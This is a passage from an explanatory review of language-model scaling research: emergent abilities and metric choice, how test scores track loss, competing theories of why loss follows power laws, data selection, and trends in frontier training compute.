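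In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that apparent jumps in ability come mainly from the choice of metric, because the same outputs can show a jump under one metric and steady progress under another. Schaeffer told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." When the researchers counted the wrong tokens in an arithmetic answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden gains of GPT models disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by changing the metric.

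#### How a metric can turn smooth change into a jump

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
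| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 80% adds an average of three correct tokens to a ten-token answer, but the share of fully correct answers rises by only 11 percentage points. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds an average of 1.5 correct tokens, and the share rises by 49 points. On a test with 100 questions, a model with 50% accuracy per token would have a 91% chance of scoring zero, so a researcher would probably see no progress up to that point.

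The same example shows how loss is related to the score. If the model gives every correct token a probability of *p*, its loss per token is *L* = −ln *p*, and for an answer of *n* tokens

*chance of a correct answer = pⁿ = e^(−nL)*

If *L* falls smoothly with compute, the score stays near zero and then rises steeply. A researcher can still predict the rise by measuring *L* in small models, extrapolating it and calculating the score. The calculation is less exact for real answers, because one error, such as a mistake in carrying a digit, can make several later digits wrong.

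A smoother metric makes forecasting easier, but it may not measure what users need. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not tell researchers to stop using strict metrics. A user who needs the correct total gains little from an answer with nine correct digits out of ten, so the jump is real for that user even if the improvement behind it is gradual.

### What remains abrupt under smoother metrics

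Later work found jumps that remain when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested partly trained models on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct choice and its Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the choices. All three measures began to improve only when loss on the training text fell below a certain level.

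Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition usefully allows a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly to count as equally advanced. But forecasters can't use it to find the loss threshold for a new task before some model has crossed it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, traced some jumps in ability to chance. A network starts training with random parameters, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models of each size from hundreds of random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.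 The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher with one model of each size would see a jump wherever a successful model followed a failed one.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They also found that highly successful models suddenly became possible when networks had three layers, well before most models of a given size succeeded.

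They found a similar pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, reset the last layer of each to random values, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as guessing. The copies' losses on the questions also formed two groups. A model three times as large scored about as well as guessing or better in every run.

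The 80 copies had nearly all their initial parameters in common, so they are weaker evidence than 80 models trained from scratch. Much of the difference between them also came from learning the answer format, not from knowledge of the subjects. Still, the results suggest that for some abilities a forecaster should predict both the probability that a training run will succeed and the score of a successful run.

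### How often do scores follow loss?

Examples of jumps do not show how common they are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 downstream tasks from a study in which Gadre and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on different collections of text. The paper counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard.

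Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- **Inverse:** scores got worse as loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- **Noisy:** scores improved overall but varied too much for a precise forecast.
- **Trendless:** scores had no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores followed an S-curve, with little change at first and then a steep rise.

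The nonmonotonic and breakthrough patterns involve structural breaks.

The choice of validation data, the held-out text on which researchers measure loss, could also change which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, both groups of models followed the same curve relating score to loss when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at a given loss. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, but those trained on C4 looked better when it was measured on code.

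A likely reason is that RedPajama contains far more code than C4. Training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without improving its ability to answer questions in English as much. Its score is then low compared with models that have the same loss on code, even if it would be high compared with models that have the same loss on ordinary text.

Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues that included ten of the same tasks. They measured loss on the same validation text for both groups of models, but scores on some tasks still followed different patterns. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first study and followed a clean curve in the second. The studies differed in the number of answer choices for this test, in their prompts and in details of their networks.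 MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study and none in the second. Lourie and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of losses in the second study. A "trendless" result may therefore mean only that the models were too similar, and some of the 28 irregular tasks might become predictable with a wider range of models.

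Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data and models came from two existing projects, which may share biases that they did not detect. They also say that their conclusion applies to current practice and that better measurement and estimation might remove some of the problems. The 39% should not be read as the share of all abilities that follow loss, because the 46 tasks were not a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%. The study does show that irregular results are common on well-known tests, so a forecaster needs to check each task before extrapolating.

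### When the training data stay the same

Loss is a much better guide to ability when models learn from the same data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They related loss on general text to loss on the correct answers to test questions, using the formula

*L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test*

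Here *E_text* and *E_test* are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of material, and *K* and *κ* are constants fitted to the data. The formula described most of the results well but was less accurate for some models early in training.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, or switching between Transformers and Mamba, a very different type of network, usually made a small difference. Model size, the length of text a model handles at once and the optimiser settings they compared had almost no effect on the curve.

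Two Llama models with 417 million parameters each had an average loss of 3.58 on five collections of general text. One was trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. On the test questions, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an average loss of 4.04, and the one trained on C4 had 4.78. A Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 4.75, almost the same as the Llama model trained on C4.

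Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the data while keeping the network and tokeniser fixed, so this comparison is an intervention in Woodward's sense. However, the models they trained themselves were small, and they used conventional methods. They mention other research in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relation between loss and accuracy.

Their results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, because loss on the correct answer can improve while accuracy stays the same. If a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 2% and its probability for a wrong answer rises from 2% to 4%, its loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69, but the wrong answer is still more probable. One of the Mamba models never scored above chance on a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the formula.

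In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the link between loss and ability to compare network designs. They trained models with two arrangements of normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a suitable range. On several tests that small models can partly solve, both designs had about the same accuracy at the same loss. A developer can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with less compute, even without being able to predict how either will perform at a larger scale. The researchers warn that this method fails when the data change.

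That condition limits what anyone can infer about frontier models. Companies often change their training data between models, and they train models further after the stage that the loss curve covers. A new model with a lower loss may therefore have gained more or less ability than the old relation would suggest.

### Learned predictors of downstream performance

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Lourie, Cho and colleagues replace the fitted formula with a neural network called NeuNeu. It takes a language model's test scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. They trained NeuNeu on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, using results from 66 tasks.

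On new runs, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, an S-curve relating average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks left out of its training. It was right 76.6% of the time about which of two runs would finish with the higher score, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve and 50% for guessing.

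For these tasks, most of the improvement came from using earlier test scores and a more flexible predictor. Adding the probabilities of individual tokens helped a little more, but average loss gave no benefit beyond the earlier scores.

NeuNeu needs data from the first fifth of a run to predict the rest, so developers cannot use it before training begins to predict what a model will be able to do. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, and they caution that scores may change differently on tasks that require a model to write its own answer.

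## Why does loss follow a power law?

A fitted power law describes how loss falls with scale but doesn't explain why. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations that researchers have proposed for the simplest case, in which developers scale up one of two resources, such as model size, while the other is plentiful. Each explanation derives a power law from different assumptions, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which one is right.

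### What would count as a mechanism?

An explanation can name the parts, activities and organisation that Machamer, Darden and Craver require of a mechanism and still be wrong. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), Craver later distinguished models of how something could work from models of how it does work. The first kind describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. To show that a model is the second kind, scientists need evidence that the parts exist and behave as described.

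The history of Boyle's law shows why the difference matters. Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a trapped gas doubles its pressure. In the *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton proved that a gas of stationary particles would obey this law if neighbouring particles repelled each other with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. He left open whether real gases are like this, and they are not. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli derived the same law from moving particles striking the container's walls. Boyle's measurements fitted both models equally well. Physicists accepted the moving-particle model in the nineteenth century partly because it also predicted other properties of gases. In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell used it to calculate that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. The result surprised him, and he later confirmed it by experiment.

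An explanation of the power law for loss needs the same sort of support. Researchers should be able to measure its parts without using the loss curve, and it should predict how the curve changes when they change one of those parts. The main candidates may also be partly compatible, because they address different levels of organisation, which *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* uses as one way to sort explanations. One candidate describes the shape of the data, another the skills a model learns, and a third how a network stores what it has learned.

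### The geometry of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) traced the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Photographs of a statue on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, their intrinsic dimension is one. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, or manifold, of dimension *d*, and that it uses additional parameters to divide the surface into smaller regions and makes a simple approximation inside each.

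The exponent follows in four steps:

1. Dividing a *d*-dimensional surface into regions of width *s* takes a number of regions proportional to *s*^(−*d*). If the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters *N*, then *s* shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*).
2. If the network fits a flat piece to a smooth function inside each region, its error is proportional to *s*².
3. The squared error is proportional to *s*⁴. The loss of a language model behaves in the same way, because its excess over the irreducible loss grows with the square of small errors in the probabilities.
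4. Substituting for *s* gives an excess loss proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*), so the exponent *α* is about 4/*d*.

In eight dimensions, for example, halving the width of the regions takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the excess loss by 16. The argument assumes plentiful data and a smooth function that varies in all *d* directions without simplifying structure. If the function has such structure, loss can fall faster, so the theory predicts only that *α* is at least 4/*d*.

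Sharma and Kaplan tested this on data whose dimension they could control. They built "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated *d* separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. 4/*α* was close to the estimated *d*.

They also tested less obvious predictions of the theory. In one test, they added the outputs of a three-input teacher and a six-input teacher. The measured dimension of the combined data was about the sum of the two parts' dimensions. But a student can learn the parts separately, so the theory predicts that the six-input part alone will set the exponent, and it did. In another test, they replaced squared error with other powers of the error. The exponent changed in proportion to the power, as step 3 implies.

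Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. If *D* training examples are scattered over the surface, the distance from a new example to the nearest one shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*), so the exponent for data should also be proportional to 1/*d*. They contrasted this with cases in which the exponent is 1 whatever the data, such as when a small model has far more examples than parameters. The small excess loss then comes from random variation in the training sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues against treating these as separate regimes. In the linear models it analyses, the scarcer resource always has the exponent that depends on the data, while the more plentiful one has an exponent of 1.

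In experiments on real images, Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of one collection into fewer, broader ones. This changed the task but not the images, and the exponent for data stayed the same. Adding random noise to the images in another collection changed the exponent substantially. Both results fit the idea that the geometry of the inputs sets the exponent. However, the measured dimension did not clearly match 4 divided by the exponent on standard image collections, although it had on the artificial data.

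The match is worse for language. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues reported for model size, 0.076, implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2 model, using a method that is less reliable above about 20. The exponent still satisfies the inequality, but so would any exponent above 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan also found a dimension of only about 7 when they measured a single passage of text, and suggested that one number may not describe the geometry of language well.

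The mismatch may be even larger. The theory concerns the excess over the irreducible loss, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit with no term for irreducible loss. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of about 0.35 implies a dimension of only 11 or 12, although that exponent comes from different models and text.

Some researchers use the formula in reverse. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of 0.54 for data and infers that its chemical data have an effective dimension of at least 7.4. This inference assumes the theory, so it is not evidence for the theory. Sharma and Kaplan had warned that the theory would be "tautological" for real data if nobody could measure the dimension independently.

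### Skills of unequal frequency

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues starts from separate pieces of knowledge and skill, some needed much more often than others. Suppose each prediction depends on one skill, and the *k*-th most common skill has the frequency

*pₖ = k^(−(a+1)) / Z*

where *a* is positive and *Z* is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. A model learns the skills in order, starting with the most common. Each time it needs a skill it lacks, its loss is higher by a fixed amount *Δ*. Once it has learned the first *n* skills, its excess loss is *Δ* times the combined frequency of all the others:

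*L(n) − L∞ = (Δ/Z) · Σₖ₍ₖ₎₌ₙ₊₁,… k^(−(a+1))*

The sum runs over every skill after the *n*-th. It is slightly smaller than the area under the curve *x*^(−(*a*+1)) from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^(−*a*)/*a*, and slightly larger than the same area from *n* + 1. For large *n* the two areas are almost equal, so

*L(n) − L∞ ≈ (Δ/(aZ)) · n^(−a)*

and the excess loss is a power law in the number of skills learned. If *a* is 1, for example, a model with the ten most common skills lacks the right one about 6% of the time, and a model with a hundred lacks it about 0.6% of the time.

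If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size and the exponent for parameters is *a*. The exponent for data is smaller because rare skills seldom appear in the training text. Among *D* examples, skill *k* appears about *D·pₖ* times. If the model needs *τ* appearances to learn a skill, the rarest skill it learns has a frequency of *τ/D*. The number of skills learned therefore grows as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), and the excess loss falls as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)). Michaud and colleagues checked the resulting link between the two exponents on artificial data.

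Marcus Hutter obtained the same exponent for data in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) with an even simpler learner. It memorises the answer to every question it sees and fails on all others, so its expected error after *D* questions is the sum of *pₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)^*D* over all questions. A question whose probability *pₖ* is much greater than 1/*D* has almost certainly come up already, so most of the error comes from rarer ones. Hutter's model has no neural network, so it gives no law for model size, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out.

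The skill theory's most distinctive prediction is that smooth loss curves conceal sudden improvements. Michaud and colleagues observed this in artificial data for which they had defined the skills. But there is no agreed list of a language model's skills, so their frequencies are hard to measure independently. The exponent that the theory must explain is also uncertain. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted loss data for six language models that Michaud and colleagues had used, adding an irreducible loss to the fit nearly doubled the exponent for model size. This also changes the skill frequencies inferred from the exponent under the theory.

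The derivation also depends on the order of learning. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates how loss falls if a learner misses some important skills while picking up less important ones. In one example, the importance of the *k*-th skill on the list falls as *k*^(−1.6), and the unbroken run of skills learned from the top grows only as the budget to the power 0.25. The exponent for loss can then be anything from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on which skills the learner acquires beyond the first gap. To determine the exponent, researchers would therefore need to measure the order in which models learn the skills, as well as the skills themselves.

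The same mathematics can also apply when the parts a network learns are not skills in any ordinary sense. Bahri and colleagues analysed networks so wide that they behave like linear models. Such a network learns mathematical patterns in its inputs, beginning with the strongest. If the strengths of the patterns fall as a power law, the total loss from the patterns it has not learned also follows a power law.

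### Features that share dimensions

A third explanation concerns how networks store information. Each feature of the input, such as a passage being in French, corresponds roughly to a direction in a space. The network's width is the number of dimensions in that space. Language models seem to store far more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere. When one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it also appear weakly active.

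Liu, Liu and Gore derived a scaling law from this interference in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). In a model of width *m*, features are directions in a space of *m* dimensions, where the squared overlap between two random directions is 1/*m* on average. If errors from interference are proportional to the overlap, the loss they cause is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss. The exponent for width is therefore 1 and hardly depends on how common different features are, because common and rare features overlap to a similar degree.

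If a network instead gives each of the most common features its own dimension and ignores the rest, the loss depends on the combined frequency of the ignored features, as in the skill theory. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in a small artificial model using weight decay, a training setting that controls how strongly parameters shrink, and observed both kinds of scaling. This intervention is useful because it directly changed superposition, the proposed mechanism.

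They also found that openly released language models have overlaps of the kind the theory requires. This evidence about the parts is separate from the loss curve, and the other two explanations largely lack such evidence for language. But it does not show that the overlaps cause most of the loss. To test that, researchers could change the overlaps in language models of the same width and see whether loss changes by the predicted amount. The theory also covers only the effect of width, and needs other mechanisms to explain why more layers, more data or longer training help.

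### Power laws from data without power laws

The skill theory depends on a power law in the data, which many people find plausible because language has several. For example, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether such power laws are necessary by training Transformers on artificial sequences without them.

They first generated a random graph, a network of 8,192 points with 53,292 links between randomly chosen pairs. A random walk on the graph starts at one point and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. The list of points visited is like a text in which each point is a word. All the points have a similar number of neighbours, about 13 on average, so no word is much more common than the others. Each neighbour of the current point is equally likely to come next. They then trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point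 on the walk.

The models' loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, and exponential curves fitted much worse. Barkeshli and colleagues then changed the graph so that the number of links per point followed a power law, with a few points having very many links. The results were similar, though the power law between loss and model size fitted slightly worse.

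This is a problem for the skill theory in its usual form. If each possible move is a skill and all are about equally common, the share that a memorising learner has not yet seen should fall exponentially with data. But learning a walk also involves estimating probabilities, which produces a power law by itself. Barkeshli and colleagues show that a program that only counts how often each move occurs has an excess loss proportional to 1/*D*. A power law for data is therefore unsurprising in this experiment, but the exponent of 0.75 still needs explaining, because the Transformers improved more slowly with data than the counting program would. The power law for model size is harder to explain.

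Barkeshli and colleagues add that their sequences have no obvious data manifold, so the geometric theory seems not to apply either. A supporter of the theory could answer that the network creates a manifold when it represents the data internally. Barkeshli and colleagues allow that power laws might develop in a model's internal activity even if the data have none. Researchers can test both possibilities by recording and measuring that activity.

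#### Simplifying language

In a second experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues kept the vocabulary of real language but removed much of its structure. Their simplest sequences reproduced only how often one token follows another in educational web pages. They generated sequences of intermediate complexity using Transformers with one or two layers trained on the web pages. They then trained new two-layer networks on each kind of sequence and on the web pages themselves. The table gives average exponents from runs with the same training settings.

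| Training sequences | Estimated irreducible loss | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponent for model size nearly halved between token pairs and the one-layer Transformer's text. This drop is several times larger than the spread among the individual fits, so it is strong evidence that the exponent changes from token pairs to richer text. The differences between the last three rows are within that spread, so the evidence for any further change is weak.

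Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that their exponents depend on which range of data they fit, and that the random-graph results required a careful search for good training settings. They suggest that the power law for model size might disappear if researchers could find the best training method for every size. Small models may often be able to represent a good solution that training fails to find. If so, part of the explanation lies in the training process, which the geometric and skill theories mostly leave out.

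### The universality hypothesis

*Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper that Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore published in June 2026, proposes that the exponents of current language models are fixed. Different data and designs would then change only the coefficients, the constants that multiply each power law. The proposal combines the superposition theory with two other mechanisms in one formula:

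*L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀*

Here *τ* is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. The network has width *m* and *ℓ* layers, *L₀* is the irreducible loss, and the three values of *c* are the coefficients.

The term for width comes from superposition. The term for depth assumes that most layers make similar small corrections with independent errors. When *ℓ* independent errors are averaged, the squared error falls as 1/*ℓ*. Liu and Gore report that the evidence favours averaging over the alternative, in which the layers trace successive steps of one smooth process and the exponent would be 3. The exponent of one-third for time comes from softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident about the next token, softmax weakens the training signal, so the remaining loss shrinks ever more slowly.

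The formula implies values for the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. The number of parameters, *N*, is roughly 12*m*²*ℓ*, where *m* is width and *ℓ* is depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, *N* grows as *m*³, so the loss from limited size falls as *N*^(−1/3). When a model sees each text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, *D*, so the loss from limited data falls as *D*^(−1/3). The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to one-third. Equal exponents also agree with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute.

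Liu and Gore fitted their formula to Chinchilla and two other families of models. The evidence is strongest for training time. When they let its exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For width and depth, they fitted three constants to the final losses of only six Pythia models, and they acknowledge that this result is less conclusive. In the Farseer family, width and depth always increase together, so their effects cannot be separated. Liu and Gore also fixed the exponents beforehand in most of their fits, so other exponents might fit equally well. They accept that the hypothesis needs more verification.

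#### Where the two results conflict

Liu and Gore cite the random-graph experiment as support for their view because it shows that loss can follow a power law when the data do not. But the results of that work are hard to reconcile with fixed exponents. The exponent for model size was 1.03 on one random graph and 0.67 on a smaller one. A smaller vocabulary needs fewer embedding parameters, which changes how parameter count relates to width and might explain some of this gap. That cannot explain the differences in the table above, where the networks had the same design and vocabulary and only the sequences changed.

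Liu and Gore could reply that the random walks and token pairs may not meet the conditions of the hypothesis. They think that exponents depend on the data while a model's predictions are spread over many options, and become fixed once the predictions are concentrated on a few. The token pairs have an irreducible loss of 5.40, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 220 equally likely tokens, so even a perfect model of them could seldom be confident. The equivalent number for the web pages is about 24.

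This reply works best for the exponent of training time, which depends on softmax. The largest change in the table is in the exponent for model size, which depends on width because the depth is fixed at two layers. To explain that change, Liu and Gore would have to show that the token pairs did not produce the required kind of superposition, or that the networks were too small for the formula to apply. They would also need a way to tell whether the required conditions hold before seeing the exponents. Otherwise, they could dismiss any unwelcome result by saying the conditions were not met.

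The experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues also have weaknesses. Their networks had two layers and handled short sequences, so the exponents might converge at larger scale. The exponents for web pages also varied with the training settings. With longer sequences, larger batches and a conventional way of setting initial parameters and learning rates, the average exponent was 0.35 for model size and 0.51 for data, compared with 0.50 and 0.41 in the table. If these differences are real, they are evidence against fixed exponents even for ordinary language. If they come from the fitting, some of the variation in the table may too.

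Other studies give mixed evidence. According to Wang's review, in models of the forces between atoms, a network design that respected the task's physical symmetries changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. In other studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues in 2022, exponents for data stayed stable through several interventions. The universality hypothesis covers current language models, so changed exponents in models of atomic forces do not refute it.

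#### A deciding experiment

An experiment could settle much of this by using artificial text to vary independently how evenly probability is spread over possible next tokens and how steeply the frequencies of patterns fall from common to rare. Researchers would train networks of many widths and depths on each combination, for long enough that limited training adds little to the loss, and estimate the exponents for width, depth and time one by one. If they generate the text from random walks, they can calculate the irreducible loss exactly, which removes a major source of error in the fits.

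If next tokens are fairly predictable in all the texts, the universality hypothesis implies that changing the pattern frequencies will change the coefficients but not the exponents. The skill theory implies that the exponents will change by amounts researchers can calculate in advance from the frequencies. The geometric theory implies that the exponents will follow the dimension measured inside the networks. Making the next tokens less predictable would then show whether the exponents stop being fixed where Liu and Gore expect. Barkeshli and colleagues proposed changing the steepness of the probabilities gradually, but left it for later work. Wang proposes a related test: measuring a network's internal geometry first, then using it to predict losses that researchers have not yet seen.

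### Selecting the data

Researchers can also choose which examples a model learns from. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues argued that a power law for data arises partly because, once a model has learned from many randomly chosen examples, most new ones add little. They analysed a very simple network and found that its error could fall exponentially with the number of examples if developers ranked the examples by difficulty and kept the right ones. It is best to keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce. Developers must also discard a growing share of the examples as the original collection grows.

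In experiments, image classifiers trained on examples selected in this way improved faster than a power law. The curve therefore depends on how people gather data as well as on the network and the subject matter. A forecast that extends the usual exponent for data assumes that developers will keep sampling in the usual way.

Neither the skill theory nor the geometric theory, in its basic form, predicts an exponential. In the skill theory, a developer who could supply exactly *τ* examples of each skill would no longer waste data on common ones. The number of skills learned would then be proportional to *D*, and the exponent would rise from *a*/(*a* + 1) to *a*. If *a* is 0.4, the exponent would rise from 0.29 to 0.40, so loss would fall faster but still follow a power law. In the geometric theory, even perfectly spaced examples leave gaps proportional to *D*^(−1/*d*), so selection should mainly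 change the coefficient. Sorscher and colleagues get an exponential because a classifier only has to locate the boundary between categories, and each well-chosen example can reduce the uncertainty about the boundary's position by a constant proportion.

This evidence is a limited guide to language models. The experiments measured classification errors on images, whereas language models estimate probabilities for thousands of possible tokens. The curves also leave out the examples that the researchers discarded, even though someone had to collect and rank those too. Sorscher and colleagues found that most existing ranking methods worked poorly on ImageNet, a large image collection, and that the best required a lot of computation.

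### The comparison with Kepler and Boyle

Simon and colleagues are encouraged by their comparison with physics. Johannes Kepler published his laws of planetary motion in 1609 and 1619, and Newton derived them from gravity in 1687. Kepler had suggested that the rotating Sun swept the planets around with a force like magnetism. His laws were accurate even though this explanation was wrong. Similarly, the power laws for loss can be reliable within their tested range even if every current explanation of them is wrong.

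The comparison is weaker as a reason to expect a simple explanation. Simon and colleagues think the predictability of loss strongly suggests one, but loss is an average over many kinds of prediction, and an average can be smooth because several processes contribute to it. Even Liu and Gore's formula, one of the simpler proposals, has three mechanisms. Another difference is that Kepler's third law relates distance to orbital period with the same exponent for every planet, whereas the fitted exponents for loss vary between training recipes. The two cases would be more alike if the universality hypothesis turned out to be true.

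Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every parameter of a neural network throughout training and repeat the experiment with one thing changed. In this respect, networks are easier to investigate than planets, which astronomers could not move to see what would happen.

Lists of successful laws also leave out the regularities that failed. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a simple formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun. It fitted the known planets and later Uranus, discovered in 1781, and the dwarf planet Ceres, discovered in 1801. The formula put the next planet at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but Neptune, discovered in 1846, is only 30 times as far away. Astronomers never found an accepted mechanism for the formula, and many now regard its early success as largely a coincidence. The power laws for loss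 are supported by far more cases than the Titius–Bode formula was.

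## What explains the growth of training compute?

The power laws for loss describe how loss falls as training compute grows, but not how fast compute grows. It grows because companies choose to pay for more of it, so any explanation of the trend has to cover money, factories and rivalry between companies as well as chips.

### The trend and its exceptions

The fivefold annual growth rate comes from the five language models with the most training compute at each date. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of such models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The rate differs for other sets of models and dates. In 2024, Epoch AI examined the ten largest AI models of any type at each date since 2010. Growth averaged 5.3-fold a year, but a curve with a structural break around 2018 fitted the data much better, with growth of 4.2-fold a year after the break. That calculation left out AlphaGo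 Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that play the board game Go and used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them reduced the rate after the break to 3.3-fold a year.

The same analysis checked the trend against GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 5 × 10²⁵. However, the fourfold rate came partly from data on models released after GPT-3. Data from before GPT-3's release supported annual growth of 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold, depending on which models were included. Those rates imply between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the end of 2023, so a forecast made in 2020 would have been much less precise.

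Each whole-number generation of GPT used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before until GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than even GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found a better use for its compute in post-training, the stage after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. With new methods for training models to reason at length, a small amount of post-training compute could improve performance as much as a large amount of pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that developers could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance.

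These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. It is also unclear whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller model's total when the large model generates training text for the smaller one.

The recent part of the trend is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether any company has trained a model at that scale.

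### Dividing the growth into factors

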